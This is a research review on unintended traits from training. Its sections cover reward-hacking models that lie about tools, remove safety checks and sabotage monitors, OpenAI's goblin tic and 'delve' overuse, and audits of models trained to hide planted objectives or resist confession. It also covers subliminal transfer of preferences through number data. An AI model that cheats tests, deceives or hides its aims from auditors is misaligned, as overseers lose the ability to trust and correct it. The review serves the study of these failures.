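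The evidence is weaker for cheating on code. Wang and colleagues studied two cheating models, and both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The toxic persona was more active in the cheating version of GPT-4o than in an honest one, but less active than in the models trained on bad advice. Both cheating models did misbehave more in two subtler ways, by claiming to have used tools they lacked and by removing safety checks to improve efficiency. In the original GPT-4o, strengthening features connected with deception and with descriptions of crimes increased these behaviours. Wang and colleagues did not report weakening those features in the cheating models, which would show whether the misbehaviour depended on them.

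### Misbehaviour that may have earned reward unnoticed

The argument that the reward never favoured the wider misbehaviour is strongest for acts that the model had no opportunity to commit in the programming tasks. It is weaker for deception, because faking a passing test result is already deceptive, much like claiming to have used a tool that wasn't available. If the prompt forbids cheating, rewarding a successful cheat also rewards disobedience.

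The model's reasoning is even harder to rule out as a cause. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and that the training system removed this reasoning before grading but kept it in the text the model learned from. The grader therefore could not reward a plan for being malicious. But if an answer passed, the update made the whole text more probable, including any plan that came before the cheat. A model that has been told not to cheat may have to justify cheating in its reasoning first, and training could reinforce that reasoning because it appears alongside successful cheats. Permission to cheat would make the justification unnecessary, so the prompt experiment would give the same result if this reasoning were the cause.

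An observation by Golechha and colleagues fits this possibility. When they penalised a model more heavily for moving away from its original behaviour, it still cheated but more often failed to mention the cheat in its reasoning. They suggest this might be why some of their models became less misaligned. But they base this on only two experiments, and the penalty could have limited misalignment in other ways.

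Researchers could check the training transcripts for malicious reasoning. If it was already present in the successful answers, and more common there than in the failures, training could have reinforced it along with the cheating. Researchers could also repeat the training but update the model only on its final answers. If the model still sabotaged and lied as often as before, those behaviours would not depend on rewarding the reasoning.

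### Replications with other models

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated both of Anthropic's set-ups with open models from the OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They rewarded passing the tests and, to a smaller extent, putting the reasoning in the right format. They also replaced the original graders, which had counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment when judging small models. Cheating appeared reliably when the prompt explained it, but wider misbehaviour did not. The table shows every run in which a model learned to cheat from documents alone, with misaligned responses in per cent:

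| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | Betley and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, first | 12.8 | 65.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 7B, second | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| OLMo 32B, first | 6.3 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 32B, second | 5.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Most of the first run's average comes from one scenario; the other five tests average about 2.4%. The 7B model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where cheating was impossible, so cheating may not account for its whole score. The 32B model's increase over its control was clearer.

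The permissive prompts did not reproduce Anthropic's result either. In the two scenarios, the highest rates of misbehaviour came from runs whose prompts encouraged cheating. But Golechha and colleagues trained only one model for each prompt, and they agreed in a reply to a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. Jose and Stastny trained five models per condition and saw a clear benefit.

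In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 in a more varied set of programming environments, where the models discovered cheats without hints or documents. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and both models attempted cheats in some unfamiliar environments. Yet they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned, so they were capable of it.

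Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a stern prohibition on cheating to the prompt. The models briefly cheated less, then resumed, and their misalignment scores hardly changed. This was a weak test of the idea that forbidden cheating teaches bad character, because the models had already learned to cheat before the prohibition was added and never mentioned the prohibition in their reasoning.

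There may be more negative results than have been published. A commenter on the post says several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way failed and went unpublished. Another commenter quotes OpenAI research that found no misaligned behaviour on two of Anthropic's tests, although successful cheating was very rare in that training.

### What the model knew beforehand

These results may differ because wider misbehaviour depends on how a model learns about cheating. Documents about reward hacking may group many separate tricks under one name and associate that name with untrustworthy AI. A model that discovers the tricks by itself might learn each as a practical technique, without that association.

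Golechha and colleagues found that the documents made two of their four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had reported no such increase. Researchers who compared a cheating model with the original model would then attribute to cheating some misalignment that the documents had caused. The right baseline is a model trained on the same documents and then in environments without loopholes.

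Documents describing the cheats cannot be essential, because Anthropic produced wider misbehaviour with hints in the prompt instead, and so did Jose and Stastny. But hints also reveal the cheats in advance, and Golechha and colleagues' hints came with a request not to use them. The closest case to ordinary training is OpenAI's o3-mini, which learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks under a weak grader. A copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Deception and sabotage of oversight increased in the cheating model, while deception fell in the other copy. Ordinary cheating can therefore have side effects, but here they were much milder than in Anthropic's study.

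Yudelson and Ivanov's models differed from Anthropic's in their pretraining, earlier safety training and variety of tasks, as well as in their exposure to information about cheating. A better experiment would use one model and one set of environments, and vary only whether the model was trained on the documents. Even without the documents, any current model may have learned about reward hacking from real discussions in its pretraining text.

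### Whether permission removes the misbehaviour or hides it

Researchers usually test an inoculated model without the permissive prompt used in training, but Dubiński and colleagues also tested prompts that resembled it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' dataset of insecure code requested for legitimate purposes, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they framed the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at 0.3%.

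The model had apparently learned the misbehaviour, but only for prompts that resembled its training. This weakens the claim that an innocent explanation stops a model from connecting bad code with bad character. The model may still form the connection but limit it to the context in which it was learned.

Anthropic's set-up should be less prone to this, because its model learned from its own answers and from reasoning as well as results. Dubiński and colleagues imitated the first condition by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it wrote itself under an inoculation prompt. The model showed no misalignment under prompts that only resembled the training prompt. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for a version trained on another model's answers. Training on reasoning as well as answers also reduced the problem but did not remove it.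 They did not use reinforcement learning, so a direct check would be to run the sabotage and deception tests on Anthropic's inoculated model with the permission to cheat still in its prompt.

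## Why OpenAI's models began to mention goblins

In the cheating experiments, researchers chose what to reward and then looked for side effects. OpenAI had to start with a behavior and find its cause when ChatGPT, already widely used, began comparing ordinary things to goblins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes lines that users reported, such as "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful personality. The company's staff could examine the answers that the models wrote during reinforcement learning and the scores those answers received, which outsiders almost never see.

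### A rise after GPT-5.1

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how common either word was. The company did not find the increases alarming at the time.

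References to the creatures increased further with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo reports complaints that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the word was concentrated in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Choosing it added hidden instructions, known as a *system prompt*, to the conversation. These required the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

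The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy's share of mentions was therefore 26.7 times its share of responses, while the same ratio for all other responses was 0.34 (33.3/97.5). On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

This is association evidence. OpenAI reasonably argues that a word the model had picked up from an internet trend would have spread more evenly. But a prompt that asks for playful language could produce mentions of goblins by itself, as OpenAI partly accepts, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. Giving the same requests and prompt to a model that had never received the Nerdy reward would show how much of the 78-fold difference came from training.

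### What the reward audit compared

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets.

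This is much better evidence than the concentration of goblin mentions among Nerdy users, because it measures the reward directly and compares answers to the same task. By the covariance rule, if answers that mention creatures receive higher rewards, training should make them more common.

OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were or how many datasets it checked. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with outputs that mention creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. If the reward did not tend to favour creatures and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would show this result by chance about 1.3% of the time. A coincidence would be more likely if OpenAI compared many rewards and picked out the most striking, although it already had a reason to suspect this one from the Nerdy traffic.

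The audit also does not show whether the reward favoured creatures or only the playful writing in which they appeared, and OpenAI's post supports both readings. Near the start, OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which would mean that training selected for them. Later it describes a process that rewards playful style, in which some rewarded answers happen to contain a tic. That would make the goblin a hitchhiking trait. News reports also differ. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* attributes the goblins to a reward that accidentally favoured creature metaphors, while Mother Jones reports that playful responses scored better. Mother Jones also says that human evaluators gave the scores, but OpenAI does not say whether people or another model produced the Nerdy reward.

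OpenAI could test whether goblins or playfulness earned the reward by replacing each "little goblin" in its logged answers with an equally playful phrase and scoring the answers again. If it was playfulness, training would still reward playful writing after goblins were suppressed, and the model could develop another tic.

OpenAI's investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A reward for a style of metaphor would explain these words more easily than a reward for the word "goblin" alone.

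### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers written without that prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked goblin mentions during training in answers with and without the prompt. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both groups, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to answers written without the prompt.

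If training changed something the model uses everywhere, goblin mentions should grow by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. A language model gives every candidate token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If training adds 0.7 to the score for "goblin" in every context, the probability of this rare word roughly doubles in every context. Suppose the word starts at 78 mentions per million answers with the prompt and 1 per million without it. Doubling both rates adds 78 mentions per million with the prompt and only 1 without it, so the rate can grow by the same proportion in both settings and still be far higher with the prompt.

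However, any other influence that raised the score for "goblin" everywhere would produce the same pattern. For example, another reward might have favoured whimsical language. The direct test is to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still increase, but OpenAI reports no such run.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether a habit trained under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned copies of small open models to use the word "goblin" in answers to all kinds of requests, each copy with a different system prompt, and then measured how often the copies used the word under other prompts. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Training with a "playful mentor" prompt spread the habit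 much less, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between that prompt and the others.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a prompt moves the model from its default persona, which they measured in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay more confined. The correlation averaged 0.72 in the Qwen3 model and 0.59 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

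If this account is right, training with a playful prompt should have confined the goblins to that prompt, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding. But Zhao and colleagues subtract the rate under one prompt from the rate under another, while OpenAI compared relative growth. By subtraction, a habit that is 78 times as common under one prompt as under another is also mostly confined to the first. Zhao and colleagues' models also learned by imitating examples full of goblins, while OpenAI's were rewarded for mentioning them.

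Their method could still help locate the habit. They ran the fine-tuned models but restored the original model's activations at selected positions in the text. In models where the habit stayed confined to the system prompt used in training, restoring the activations at that prompt's positions greatly reduced it. In the "helpful assistant" model, restoring those at the start of the assistant's turn, where the text is the same under every prompt, worked better. OpenAI could run this comparison on GPT-5.4 to learn whether mentions of goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt depend on the same representations.

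Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no special system prompt. In the Qwen3 model trained as a "helpful assistant", the share of answers mentioning goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts and rose slightly to 61.0% under the training prompt.

### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If former Nerdy users' conversations had then mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have dropped by about two thirds. This natural experiment removed the prompt from a model that had already learned to mention goblins. It therefore supports the claim that the prompt increased the mentions, but provides little evidence about why the model had learned to produce them.

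GPT-5.5 gives better evidence about the effect of training because OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. It still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the Nerdy prompt could not have caused the increase. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI suggests that this created a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the answers generated during reinforcement learning, some of those answers became fine-tuning examples, and the model trained on them mentioned goblins even more often. The next model could therefore learn the habit from these examples without being rewarded for it.

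Imitation alone does not make a habit more common. A model that perfectly imitates examples with goblins in 1% of them will mention goblins in 1% of its answers. For the rate to rise, goblins must be more common in the examples than they were in the earlier model's ordinary answers. Including Nerdy answers in the examples without the Nerdy prompt would be enough. If goblins are 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers, a set of examples with 2% Nerdy answers and 98% ordinary ones has about 2.5 times the ordinary rate of goblins (0.02 × 78 + 0.98 × 1). OpenAI does not say whether its fine-tuning data mixed answers in this way.

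GPT-5.5 may also simply have learned to mention goblins from the Nerdy reward, which may still have been in use because training began before OpenAI had found the cause. The fine-tuning data contained goblins, so the model could plausibly have inherited the habit through that data, but this doesn't show how much inheritance contributed. Researchers could separate the two causes with four training runs from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and the creature examples. OpenAI instead dropped the reward and filtered the training data together, so if goblins disappear from later models, that won't show which change was responsible.

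For GPT-5.5 itself, OpenAI relied on an instruction in Codex, which The Decoder reports tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction. Outsiders can use it to check whether GPT-5.5 still has the habit, but they cannot check OpenAI's explanation because the rewards, sampled answers and fine-tuning data are private.

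### Where the first goblins came from

A reward can make a model mention goblins more often only if some of the sampled answers already mention them. OpenAI does not explain why some did. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT's goblin problem* attributes the model's choice of this category of words to random variation in the text that language models generate, which rewards then shape. That would explain how an unusual word first appeared, but not why it was "goblin" rather than another unusual word.

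Online commentators raised the same question. One suggested that the model had picked up the word from a well-known AI blogger's post calling GPT-5 his "research goblin", but dropped the idea after learning that users had noticed goblins in April 2025, months before the post. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1.

Pretraining text contains a lot of fantasy fiction, and the Nerdy prompt, which celebrates the world's strangeness, may make words from that fiction more likely. OpenAI could measure this by giving the prompt to the base model and each later checkpoint, then counting how often each creature appears in the answers. If goblins already outnumbered gnomes and pixies in the base model's answers, their lead came from pretraining. If all these creatures were about equally rare, chance may have determined which one became common. In that case, repeating the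 reinforcement learning with new random seeds should sometimes lead the model to mention a different creature most often.

### "Delve", studied from outside

Researchers without access to a company's logs have had to study verbal tics indirectly. The best-known of these tics is "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. They identified 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscores", that had surged for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human scientists did.

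Juzek and Ward then found that the words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which weakens the idea that the model was just reproducing the frequencies in its training text. They also checked a collection of texts from different varieties of English and found no support for some commentators' suggestion that "delve" came from raters who spoke Nigerian English or another variety in which it was common. Since OpenAI's training data is secret, neither check is conclusive.

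Juzek and Ward could not obtain ChatGPT's base model either, so they used two versions of Meta's Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones for the base model (1.633 against 1.616 on a measure of uncertainty per word), but clearly more predictable for the post-trained chat model (0.886 against 1.051). Post-training seems to have moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but the measure covers the whole text, not just the 21 words.

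Juzek and Ward (2025) counted individual words instead in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had Llama 3.2's three-billion-parameter base model and its post-trained version, Instruct, continue nearly 10,000 abstracts from their first halves. The table shows some of the largest increases, in occurrences per million words.

| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
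| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The base model wrote about 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 means only one or two occurrences, and the exact size of the increase is unreliable. "Radar" probably became more common only because a few abstracts were about radar. The general pattern is more convincing, since 28 of 32 words that earlier research had flagged as typical of AI also became more common in the Instruct model.

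Both studies also tested whether raters like such words. In 2024, 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without them and showed no significant preference overall. When the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence, about 58% chose the version without them. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI.

In the 2025 study, the researchers recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. They removed every abstract containing "delve" or another notorious word, so the experiment doesn't test "delve". Each remaining pair contained one abstract with many of the words that Llama Instruct favours and one with few. After excluding careless participants, the researchers kept 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of these words.

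Juzek and Ward report this difference as highly significant, but that test treats all the ratings as independent. Their other analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, but the paper's significance test for this analysis compares the preference with zero instead of 50%. The evidence that raters prefer these words is therefore weaker than it first appears.

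The preference is also very small compared with the change it is supposed to explain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing one kind of abstract 52.4% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. At an optimisation strength of 1, that gap would make the favoured kind about 10% more common relative to the other. "Nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, which would require a strength of about 46. Abstracts containing that word won only 46.6% of their comparisons, so participants didn't favour it. Meta's raters may have had stronger preferences, or may have made their choices before the word got a bad reputation.

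Fine-tuning could also be responsible for the overused words. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that fine-tuning produces such words. But the two Llama versions differ in both fine-tuning and human feedback, and fine-tuning can change a model's habits, as it did with opinion sycophancy. If the fine-tuning examples included text by an earlier model, Llama could have learned the words from that text, as OpenAI's models may have learned to mention goblins. Juzek and Ward warned in 2024 that the overused words of current models would become training data for later models.

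### Scoring a sentence with and without the tic

With open reward models, outsiders can run the editing test that OpenAI did not report. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. In 52.8% of the 307 cases the researchers analysed, it was correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested X.

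Peng and colleagues rewrote each "not X, but Y" as "Y, not X", which keeps the content but changes the form, and scored both versions with five open reward models. Three of them scored the original higher in 68–77% of comparisons that weren't ties, even where the construction was unnecessary. A fourth showed a weak tendency in the same direction, and the fifth tended to score the rewritten version higher. The first three still favoured the original when the researchers kept only pairs that another model had rated equal in general quality. This is close to direct evidence that some reward models give higher scores to the form itself, and there is no similar evidence for "goblin".

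The construction also became more common during training. In all five families of open models studied, the fine-tuned model used it more than the base model, and in the two families with a checkpoint after preference training, the rate rose again. In the preference data for those two families, the chosen answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain it than the rejected ones. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on a similar habit of emphatic correction, says human feedback is probably the main cause, but that its measurements cannot establish this because they include no base model.

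Peng and colleagues also do not claim to have found the cause. They propose training models from the same starting point, with several seeds, on preference pairs that differ only in whether they contain the construction. However, their open models may not help explain the commercial ones. Ten of the twelve checkpoints used the construction less than the human writers did, so whatever made it so common in the commercial models may be absent from the training that outsiders can repeat.

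## A planted hidden objective, investigated with and without the training history

OpenAI's explanation of the goblins may well be right, but nobody can check it against a known cause. Researchers can do that kind of check when they plant the cause themselves. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden property, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the property is. The first team can then check the other teams' answers.

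### An audit with a known answer

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit systematic biases in RLHF reward models and to conceal this, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

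Anthropic has since repeated the three stages of the original training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The first stage simulates extra pretraining with synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models. The finished model pursued the objective in situations unlike its training and hid it during automated attempts to draw it out.

An objective like this is harder to find than a single habit because a model that exploits many biases may show many quirks that seem unrelated. An investigator who finds one quirk still has to work out the objective that connects it to the others.

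Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replaces them with an automated investigator, a language model that can chat with the target, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. The investigator solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so pooling may have helped mainly by giving the investigators more chances to find the right hypothesis.

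Anthropic found that the training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. This supports the view that access to the training history helps. But Anthropic developed the investigator on the same model it was tested on, so it may succeed less often on other models.

### Fifty-six models without their training data

Sheshadri and colleagues tested investigators that had no training data to search. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using synthetic documents that described it or sample conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and method of training against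 confession.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
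| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the target model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus plain text continued by the target model | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model prepared many varied prompts at once. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat. The most successful technique, which has the target continue ordinary text instead of answering as an assistant, succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Results were much worse for models that had learned from demonstrations and had received the more effective training against confession, where no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

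Prompting can also recover traces of missing training data. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation. But when the target model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training conversations. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

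Investigators sometimes had good evidence but did not reach the right answer. One model was trained to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed active features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Summaries of its test conversations described this directly, but investigators misread it as sycophancy.

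An audit also has to avoid flagging harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide their aims, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. Access to the training data matters more when a model is designed to conceal its objective. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only converse with the model missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured, while screening the training data flagged planted examples.

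### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An investigator without the training data may still have copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used such pairs to infer what the fine-tuning was about:

1. They ran both copies on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the first five tokens.
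2. At each position $j$, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged over the passages:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

3. They translated the average difference into the tokens it makes most likely.
4. They added a magnified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests, and read the results.

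The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the passages were unrelated to it. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers magnified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response promoted high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an automated investigator based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. Another language model graded the investigator's conclusions from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that the investigator had identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning, while a 4 required specific details.

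| What the investigator could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with both copies, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation comparison, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation comparison and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

These rates are not comparable with those in *AuditBench*, where the models had learned to resist confessing and the investigator had to name a behaviour. The rates within the table can be compared fairly, and they strongly favour looking inside both copies. This method also worked in a smaller test where the earlier copy was the base model, so the difference between the copies included all the post-training as well as the planted facts.

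Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes whatever the text. To check, they restored the original model's activations along the direction of the trace and changed nothing else. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary text it fell in two of them, while in the third, restoring almost any direction did damage. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have selected for the trace itself, because the loss on these documents was lower when the model constantly favoured their subject.

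If this explanation is right, the trace should fade when the training data covers many subjects, and it did. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of both, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the planted facts less well, especially a small Llama model, so the trace may have faded partly because there was less to find. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and tasks, left little or no readable trace.

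This may help to explain an odd result in *AuditBench*. Tools that read the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made little difference on the equivalent models trained on demonstrations. Half of the demonstration data was general conversation, about the proportion that hid the trace in Minder and colleagues' experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues could test this explanation by adding the same proportion of unrelated text to the documents.

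Other methods try to recover a behaviour without the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Goel and colleagues, who trained an interpreter to describe hidden behaviours from the differences between two models' parameters. Anthropic has developed "introspection adapters", which train a model to report what it learned in fine-tuning.

### A preference passed on through numbers

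The cause of a trait can be hard to see even in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A "teacher" model is told to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may now answer "cat".

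Nief and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended heavily on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. An auditor who tested the model without that prompt could easily have missed the preference.

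Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer by the parameters that the two models share at the start. The simplest case is a student that copies the teacher's numerical outputs directly. Suppose that giving the teacher its love of cats changed the shared parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how each output responds to each parameter. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

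$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. The student's change can never point away from the teacher's, even if the input is a list of numbers. The result doesn't establish that the student will move far enough to prefer cats. It also gives no guarantee for a student with different parameters, whose outputs respond differently. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from independent random values.

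### How far the models must be related

Requiring shared starting values has turned out to be too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from small Pythia and OLMo models under different settings, and compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, which would rarely exceed about 6% by chance. For those students only, it also shows the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

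| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: median rise, in points | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: median rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting values only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "pretraining data" means the order of the texts, since all these models were trained on the same ones; for OLMo it means the texts themselves. Transfer occurred even when teacher and student shared neither starting values nor pretraining data, and also between the two families, but it was far weaker than within one model. Shared starting values clearly helped in Pythia but made no visible difference in OLMo. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to need long training that damaged the student's general language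 ability, so developers may see less of it in practice.

These results count against *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student need the same starting values so that both link a bias to the same shifts in numbers. Separate models may sometimes develop similar links. Text with more meaning than numbers can also transmit more, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

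Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on how they fine-tune the student. Many use *LoRA*, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called its rank. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA. LoRA could still cause much of the effect in the larger chat models that Nief and colleagues studied.

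### What an auditor could see in the data

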